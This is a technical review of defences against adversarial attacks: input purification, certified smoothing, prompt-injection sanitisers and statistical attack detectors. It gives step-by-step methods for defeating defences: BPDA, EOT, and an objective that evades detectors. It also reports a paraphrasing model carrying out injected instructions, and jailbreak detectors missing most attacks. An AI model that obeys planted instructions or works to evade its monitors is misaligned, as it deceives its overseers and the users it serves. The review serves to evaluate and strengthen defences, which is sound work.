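Adversarial training can protect a model against attacks it did not see in training, although critics sometimes say it cannot. StruQ cut the success rate of TAP, a search-based attack, by about nine-tenths, even though its training included no searches. Training on embedding perturbations, which contain no words, also protects against attacks made of words. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

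A narrower version of the criticism, that protection weakens as attacks move away from the strategies used in training, is easier to defend. Developers also cannot tell in advance how far the protection extends. Without a perturbation budget to define which changes an attacker may make, a low attack success rate describes only the attacks tested and the effort put into them.

Adversarial training does make attacks harder. A short hand-written injection may be enough against an undefended model, while a model with good adversarial training can often withstand hundreds of attempts by a small attacking model. This helps more against attackers who send the same text to thousands of targets and move on when it fails than against someone who can profit from a single success and has time to study the model. Training can also create new weaknesses, such as SecAlign's tendency to ignore the last instruction,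 and He and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of attack and training cannot find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. Self-play can find some of these if the attacker keeps discovering new strategies.

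## Sanitising inputs before the model sees them

An operator can leave a trained model unchanged and clean each input before it reaches the model. The model f then classifies g(x) instead of x, where g is the cleaning step. This works with models that somebody else trained, and the operator does not have to list the expected attacks in advance. Every method of this kind assumes that cleaning will destroy the attack but preserve the content. For example, a little rounding, blurring or noise should ruin a carefully tuned perturbation but leave a picture of a cat recognisable.

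### Rounding, smoothing and compressing images

A standard image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which is more detail than a classifier usually needs. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes two ways to remove some of that detail. One reduces the colour depth by rounding every value to one of a few levels, and the other smooths the image so that neighbouring pixels differ less.

Suppose the defender rounds pixel brightness to eight levels, about 36.4 steps apart, and the attacker may change each value by 8 steps. A value of 100 rounds to 109, and still does after any permitted change, so rounding removes the attack on that pixel. A value of 92 also rounds to 109, but if the attacker lowers it to 84, it rounds to 73, turning a change of 8 steps into one of 36. When values are spread evenly, rounding erases about 78% of the attacker's changes and makes the other 22% about 4.5 times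 as large. The average change is still 8 steps, so rounding would do little to weaken an attack on a linear classifier with many inputs. Deep networks are less regular, but for the same reason, erasing most of a perturbation need not make it harmless to them.

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern instead of the value of each pixel, usually rounding the fine patterns most heavily. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG, colour-depth reduction, and cropping with rescaling, along with two more elaborate methods. *Total variance minimisation* drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as the remaining pixels allow. *Image quilting* rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

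Guo and colleagues' best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the defence, and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They attributed the strength of the two elaborate methods to their randomness and non-differentiability, which leaves an attacker without a usable gradient.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

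1. Choose a noise level t between 0 and 1, and replace the image x with √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t to 0, removing the noise step by step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this shrinks the image values by about 5% and adds noise roughly five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores detail using what it learned about clean images.

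Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. But noise also removes the image's content, and with too much noise the diffusion model may restore a different object. The best noise level depended on the attack and ranged from 0.075 to 0.15.

In the first results, DiffPure had 89.0% clean and 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% robust accuracy for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to handle unfamiliar attacks, where adversarial training is weak. A network trained against per-pixel changes had 49.0% accuracy against those changes, 19.2% against changes with a limited ℓ2 length, and 4.8% against slight bending of the image. With DiffPure, the figures were 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

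Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use and could not undo colour changes. They attacked the whole system, including the purification step, but the attack turned out to be too weak.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Rounding is a simple case of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack without making the model robust. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker with a better search method can find them.

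*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three features of a defence that obscure gradients. Steps such as rounding and JPEG compression make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. Random steps give a different gradient on every run. Long chains of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

They also listed five signs that an evaluation has run into masking:

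- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Each of these results is odd because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. Later researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of masking. An evaluator who sees none of them still has to attack the defence properly.

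### Attacking through the cleaning step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. It relies on the fact that a cleaning step is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unaltered, can therefore stand in for g when the attacker computes gradients:

1. Run the image through the real cleaning step and the real classifier, and record the loss.
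2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at the cleaned image g(x).
3. Pass this gradient straight back to the original image, as if g had done nothing.
4. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and keep the total change within the budget.
5. Repeat, usually for more steps than an ordinary attack needs, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

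The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows how BPDA gets past rounding. The input is again (0.6, 0.4), the correct label is +1 and the budget is 0.3. The defender now rounds both values to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so the classifier receives (0.5, 0.5) and gives a score of 0.5, which is correct. The true gradient is zero because of the rounding, so an ordinary gradient attack would stop here. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it lowers the first value and raises the second. With steps of 0.1, the input becomes (0.5, 0.5) and then (0.4, 0.6), and the score stays at 0.5 both times. The third step reaches (0.3, 0.7), which rounds to (0.25, 0.75) and gives a score of −0.25, so the classifier outputs the wrong label.

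If the identity is a poor match for g, the attacker can use any smooth function that resembles g more closely. The attacker uses this replacement only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then fooling a different system.

Random cleaning steps call for expectation over transformation (EOT). One random crop gives a gradient that may help only against that crop, so the attacker averages:

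1. Draw k random versions of the cleaning step.
2. Run the image through each version and compute the gradient.
3. Average the k gradients and take one step in that direction.
4. Draw new versions and repeat.

The average approximates the gradient of the expected loss, so the attack tends to find a perturbation that works for most draws. An attacker can combine both techniques by using BPDA inside each of the k runs, as Athalye and colleagues did against image quilting.

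### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept to the threat model that each paper had set. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

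| Defence | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|
| Encode each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Flag inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | 5% |
| Transform the image (Guo and colleagues) | 0% |
| Switch off random neurons | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 0% |
| Move the image to a more probable one nearby (PixelDefend) | 9% |
| Replace the image with a similar generated one (Defense-GAN) | 55% |
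| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47% |
| Adversarial training in two stages | 15% |

The figures come from different data sets and budgets, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Defense-GAN, for example, was attacked on handwritten digits, a far easier task than the others.

With the strongest transformations, accuracy had stayed above 60% in Guo and colleagues' tests, but here it fell to zero, even at the smallest budget those tests had used. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried. They had considered an attack on a much larger set of random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a sample of the choices at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

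Encoding pixels as ones and zeros made adversarial training less effective. The encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with an image from its generator, on the assumption that the generator cannot produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that it can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would pass through unchanged. The actual defence kept 55% accuracy under attack because it copied images imperfectly and accidentally disrupted some of the attacks.

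### Re-tests of diffusion purification

DiffPure was harder to test because its diffusion model runs many times for each image, and computing an exact gradient normally requires storing every intermediate result in memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation numerically, but the numerical errors weakened their attack.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a version of the process with fewer denoising steps. They also found that AutoAttack was a poor choice against a randomised defence, since it left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, whereas PGD with EOT left it with 46.8%. According to *ADBM* (2024), even the tests of that period were too weak, because they used either incomplete gradients or too few attack steps and random draws.

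*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient with checkpointing. The computer saves only the intermediate images and the noise, then works backward, recalculating one denoising step at a time and multiplying the gradients together. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

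| Purifier and data | Robust accuracy in earlier kind of test | In re-test | Re-test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP (another diffusion purifier), CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 40.9% | 22% | Du and colleagues |
| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 6.1% | Du and colleagues |

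The ImageNet re-test used only 100 images, so its result could easily be several points off. The CIFAR-10 re-tests used about 510 images each.

BPDA, which had worked so well in 2018, left DiffPure with 86.1% accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments. When BPDA computes gradients, it replaces the defence with the identity function, which is presumably too crude a substitute for a long series of denoising steps. A defence that withstands BPDA may therefore still fail against an attack that uses the exact gradient.

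DiffPure still has some value. Its robust accuracy of 42.8% is close to the 44.0% that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has on RobustBench, although the attacks and image samples differ. Du and colleagues also measured 93.3% clean accuracy for DiffPure when they combined 50 purifications of each image, compared with 87.1% for the 2017 network. Adversarial training has since reached 73.7% robust accuracy with equally high clean accuracy, and it does not need to run a diffusion model on every input.

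Randomness also makes purification harder to test. If purification fails one time in ten on a particular attacked image, a test that purifies the image once will usually count a success for the defence. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticised earlier tests for ignoring this.

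Kassis and colleagues also disputed that a diffusion model always pulls an image back towards clean data. They proved that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect targets the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images. Their low-frequency attack makes broad, gradual changes that are hard for a denoiser to distinguish from real content. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on a sample of 64 images. The attack aims to keep the image looking similar instead of obeying the usual per-pixel limit, so this result is not comparable with those in the table. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which was more robust, but any new purifier needs the same adversarial re-testing by outsiders.

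A designer can make such testing easier. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) pairs an adversarially trained classifier with a simpler generative model, chosen partly because evaluators can compute exact gradients through it. The simpler model reconstructs complex images less well, which somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Cleaning web pages for a shopping agent

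AI agents that read screenshots give attackers a practical reason to alter images. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested cleaning methods on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images. The agent saw a web-shop page with five products and had to choose the one the user had asked for. It chose correctly on about 93% of unaltered pages. The attacker wanted the agent to choose one particular wrong product, and could change each pixel value in that product's photo by up to 64/255. People could see such changes but still recognised the products.

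The table shows the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly. The unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the cleaning step. The aware attacker optimised the photo through the cleaning step, using BPDA for JPEG and averaging over random draws for the other cleaning methods.

| Cleaning step | Points lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
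| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise (standard deviation 16/255) | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and added noise appeared to protect the agent mostly because the attacker didn't know about them. With either defence, the agent's final score is below the 20% expected from random choice, because the attack steers it towards one particular product.

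The diffusion purifiers did much better, but their last two figures are upper bounds. The attack averaged over only two random draws per step, whereas Du and colleagues used 20. Given the history of DiffPure, a stronger attack would probably lower both figures. The 57.5% is also uncertain by about 12 points either way, because it comes from a sample of 60 pages.

Lin and colleagues also found cases in which purification damaged content the agent needed. On questions about text in photographs, a purifier that first shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points. Running the purifier on overlapping tiles of the full-size image, and taking a vote over 20 runs, reduced the loss to 4.0 points. On the shop pages, purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. The agent bases its choice on those photos,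 so the pixels the attacker alters are also the ones the defender most needs to preserve.

One purifier in the study estimates how much noise each image needs. This did not help, because a broad, gradual perturbation looked like ordinary content, so the estimate hardly rose. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the agent chose correctly on 56.7% of the attacked pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount.

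### Randomised smoothing

Added noise can give a proven guarantee if the defender uses many noisy copies instead of one. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the attacker's perturbation has an ℓ2 length below

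R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The proof works because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For any classifier, a shift of length d lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. In the example, a shift of 0.25 leaves the top class with a probability of at least 91%. At 0.58, the two classes could be equally likely. Because this bound holds for every attack within the radius, gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

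Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations of length 0.5. They knew of no other certified defence that was practical on images as large as ImageNet's.

A radius of 0.58 allows a change of less than 3 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value requires a radius of 1.74, which means a σ of about 0.75 at the same probabilities. Few classifiers would still recognise 99% of copies with three times as much noise. The shop-page attacker could change a product photo by a length of 76, far beyond any radius of this kind.

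Gaussian noise also certifies robustness only within an ℓ2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

The defender must also estimate p_A by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 93%, which gives a radius of roughly 0.37 at σ = 0.25. Larger radii need thousands of copies of each image. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change within that radius, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

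### Marking, paraphrasing and deleting in text

Text has no natural equivalent of a little Gaussian noise, and a planted instruction can be an ordinary sentence that still works after small changes. Sanitisers for language models therefore have to work on the text's structure or meaning.

Marking, the method that changes the input least, puts tags around each outside passage and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Some versions add a warning about planted instructions or repeat the user's request after the passage. The text stays intact, but the protection depends on the model obeying the tags. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, describe such methods as brittle against sophisticated attacks. In their tests, two kinds of injection succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against a prompt with a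 warning, about as often as with no defence. Another kind succeeded only 0.2% of the time even with no defence. The tests measured success by looking for keywords in the replies, which makes such extreme figures less reliable.

Paraphrasing has a second language model reword the passage before the main model reads it. This can break attacks that depend on an exact string of tokens, such as the suffixes found by GCG. But the paraphrasing model also has to read any instruction planted in the passage, and Datta and colleagues found that it carried out the attacker's task itself in 82.7% of cases. The main model then looked safe because the instruction never reached it. Such a failure may be tolerable if the paraphrasing model has no access to tools or private data, but the main model may still receive the result of the attacker's task instead of the passage.

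A sanitiser can instead delete the planted instruction and keep the rest. PromptArmor and DataFilter, two tools from 2025, use language models for this, so an attacker can try to manipulate the filter too. On the two kinds of injection that defeated the warning, PromptArmor did no better. The alternative that Datta and colleagues propose, SONAR, uses a small model that only judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another:

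1. Split the outside text into sentences.
2. Score how strongly each sentence conflicts with the user's request.
3. Pick out sentences whose scores are unusually high for that text, or that read like commands.
4. Add neighbouring sentences that also conflict with the request or are closely connected in meaning to those already chosen.
5. Delete all of these and rejoin the rest in the original order.

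On AlpacaFarm, a set of short everyday tasks, SONAR kept the success rate of standard injections below 2% with Llama-3-8B as the main model. Without step 4, attacks that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 25.5% of the time. SONAR took between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for DataFilter. Instructions planted in programming tasks were harder to remove, and still succeeded 15.0% of the time.

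SONAR deletes at least one sentence from almost every text, even a harmless one. On clean AlpacaFarm tasks, this lowered the score for attempting the user's task by 2.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the main model. The real loss of usefulness could be larger, because the score didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and the clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so one deletion could remove half of the material. Filters that block a suspicious document outright remove all of its content.

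Datta and colleagues also attacked SONAR with knowledge of how it works. They used GCG to make planted sentences appear less contradictory, and at most 1.9% of these attacks succeeded. The search targeted only one of SONAR's scores, though, so an attack on all of them could succeed more often. Another attack mixed the planted command with harmless sentences. It almost never took control of the assistant, but it lowered the assistant's score on the user's task to between 0.67 and 0.69 out of 1, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants the assistant to fail.

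Diffusion purifiers for text are at an earlier stage. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main ones, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. It describes extending image attacks to text as straightforward but not yet done, so the lack of a successful attack is weak evidence that these purifiers are secure.

### Why text cannot be escaped like a database query

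Database programmers can reliably clean text by *escaping* it. In an SQL query, a single quotation mark ends a piece of data, so the apostrophe in O'Brien could end the data early and let whatever follows run as a command. The program therefore writes the mark twice, and the database reads the pair as one ordinary character. This works because SQL has fixed rules about which characters end a piece of data, and the database software always follows them. Escaping also loses no information, since the database stores the name exactly as the user typed it.

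A language model has no such list of characters. "Please forward this to the whole team" contains no symbol that turns it into a command, and an attacker can phrase the same request in countless other ways or in another language. Encoding the passage does not solve the problem either, because a model that can decode the text well enough to summarise it can also decode any instruction inside it.

Whether the assistant should follow an instruction in its input may also depend on what the user wants. If an email contains a request to forward it, a user who asks for a summary wants the assistant to report the request, while a user who says "deal with this email" may want the assistant to carry it out. A sanitiser that deletes the request fails both users, and one that keeps it leaves the decision to the model.

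## Detecting attacks as statistical outliers

An operator who can't reliably clean an input can still try to detect that something is wrong with it, then reject it or check it further. Researchers long thought this was easier than classifying an attacked input correctly, because a detector doesn't have to work out what the original was. The usual method is outlier detection, which defenders also use to filter training sets. At run time, though, most detectors have to judge each input as it arrives.

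### From a score to an alarm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect normal inputs and describe them statistically, usually through the features that one of the network's later layers computes.
2. Choose a score s(x) that is high when an input x looks unlike them.
3. Score a second set of normal inputs, called calibration data, and set the threshold τ so that only a small share α of them score above it.
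4. Score each new input in use, and flag it if s(x) > τ.
5. Reject flagged inputs, send them to a person or a slower check, or let them through and log them.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes a detector for altered images and sets its threshold this way, with α = 2%.

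Steps 1 to 4 need no examples of attacks, which is the method's main attraction. But the method assumes that attacks score higher than normal inputs and that future normal inputs will resemble the calibration data.

The data used to set a detector's threshold can easily be unrepresentative. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead cut false alarms to between 3% and 5%, but it also reduced the share of jailbreaks that MTK caught on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%.

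### Four measures of how unusual an input is

*Kernel density* measures how many training examples lie close to the input. Write φ(x) for the output of the network's last hidden layer, and x₁ to xₙ for the training examples of the class that the network assigns to x:

density(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 only about 0.0001. The detector flags inputs with a low density. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) proposed this score and a second one, which measures how much the network's answers vary when random neurons are switched off.

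*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the average of normal inputs, allowing for how those inputs vary:

d(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the normal features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more unusual because the two features normally move together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in every layer of the network and combines the results into one score.

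*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) estimates how many directions the data spread in around an input. If rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, the usual estimate from k neighbours is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many dimensions the data has around a point, using the distances to the point's nearest neighbours. Five neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give an estimate of 3.6. Distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.0 give 25, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) used this estimate to detect adversarial examples, on the assumption that an attack pushes an image off the thin surface where natural images lie. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu,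 Chen and Yu (2018) found that the estimate was ineffective when the attacker had made the examples against a different network.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two whole samples, one of them known to be normal:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z)

The x's come from the normal sample and the z's from the suspect one, and k is a measure of similarity, such as the exponential in the density formula. If both samples come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the defender pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recomputes the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

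Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried the test on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. A batch of 50 adversarial examples was often enough for a confident detection. But the test applies to the batch as a whole, so an operator can't use it to decide which inputs to reject, and a single attack in a batch of ordinary inputs hardly changes the averages. Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained the model to assign adversarial examples to an extra output class. This caught over 80% of attacks on two of the three data sets.

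### When attacks are rare

Suppose 10 of every million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,000 is real. A person who spends a minute on each alert would need about 167 hours to find those ten attacks.

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect rate would catch only one more attack in every ten million inputs. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the alerts to be real. If the same detector ran on a service under heavy attack, where 1% of inputs were attacks, half of its alerts would be real.

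Papers on detection often report the AUROC, which hides how well a detector works when false alarms must be rare. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all normal traffic. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 over twelve kinds of jailbreak, but it caught only 17.4% of the attacks when the threshold was set for 1% false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors on four language models, and none had an average detection rate above 41.6% at that false-alarm rate.

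Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of jailbreak when its actual false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and 100% when that rate was 7.6%. The attacker in these tests used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three trained a network to recognise attacks or added an output class for them. Three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which they vary most. Two compared distributions, one using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the other kernel density estimation. Two checked whether the network's answer stayed the same, one after random changes to the network and the other after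 blurring the image.

The first test used an attacker who didn't know a detector was present but had a stronger attack than most of the original papers had used. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. In the second test, the attacker designed the attack around the detector. The table covers eight of the detectors and compares the sizes of changes with those needed against an unprotected network.

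| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks (digits) | Caught 98.5% | All attacks succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Defeated, with changes 34% larger |
| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on digits but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated |
| Principal components of inner layers | Over 90% false alarms | No special attack needed |
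| MMD | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No special attack needed |
| Kernel density | Worked on digits but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Switching off random neurons | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded, with changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of weaker attacks | Defeated, with no larger changes |

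The two detectors left out of the table did no better. One closely resembled the detector in the first row. The other trained the classifier on a few principal components, which made the classifier less robust than an ordinary image network.

Some of the failures show how a difference between clean and attacked data can mislead a designer. The principal components of the pixels separated attacked digits from clean ones only because the borders of those images are almost always black and the attack had brightened them slightly. An attacker could leave the borders unchanged, and photographs have no such borders. With kernel density on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, so the detector scored them as more normal than the clean images.

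The aware attacker's method was to add the detector's score to the quantity that the attack already minimised:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′)]

The first term keeps the change small, and ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The new term, ℓ_det, is positive while the input looks suspicious to the detector and zero once it looks normal enough. For kernel density, Carlini and Wagner set ℓ_det to zero when the density at x′ was at least that of the median training example. The constant c balances the terms. The attacker then uses gradient descent to search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

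A simple linear case suggests why evading the detector as well as the classifier usually requires only a slightly larger change to the image. Suppose the classifier's score changes fastest in one direction and the detector's score changes fastest in another, 60° away. The attacker can move at right angles to the detector's direction, which leaves the detector's score unchanged, and still make 87% as much progress against the classifier. Making the same progress as before therefore requires a change only about 15% larger. In an image with thousands of pixel values, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the increase is even smaller.

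The new term in the attack's objective has to suit the search for adversarial examples. The random-neuron detector still caught 60% of the attempts in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then made the attack fool many fixed versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and it succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, though the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal to people.

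Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. An attacker who trained a copy on separate data also succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class detector.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, disputed the result for MMD. They replaced the simple similarity measure with one learned by a deep network, and adjusted the test to allow for inputs that aren't independent. With these changes, MMD did detect adversarial batches. Later work such as *USAD* (2026) continues in this direction, but these tests still compare batches of inputs, so they are better suited to warning an operator about an attack campaign than to blocking individual inputs.

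### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier. The detector in the theorem either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

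The new classifier handles an input z, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose z is a clean image x altered by up to ε/2, and the detector is robust on x. The search in step 2 always finds an input the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different input first, but that input is also within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The classifier therefore labels any such z correctly.

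Step 2 makes the classifier impractical, since nobody can search all the images around an input when the detector is a deep network. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A claim to detect attacks at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at 4/255.

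Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of ℓ2 length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The Mahalanobis detector from 2018 implied a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy against changes of 10/255 per pixel. That still exceeds the 73.7% that the best classifier on RobustBench reaches against smaller changes of 8/255.

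Such a claim is either a huge breakthrough or a mistake, and most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. The theorem doesn't prove the papers wrong, because unlimited computing at run time might conceivably make classifiers more robust, but it gives reviewers a quick way to spot results that need a much harder test.

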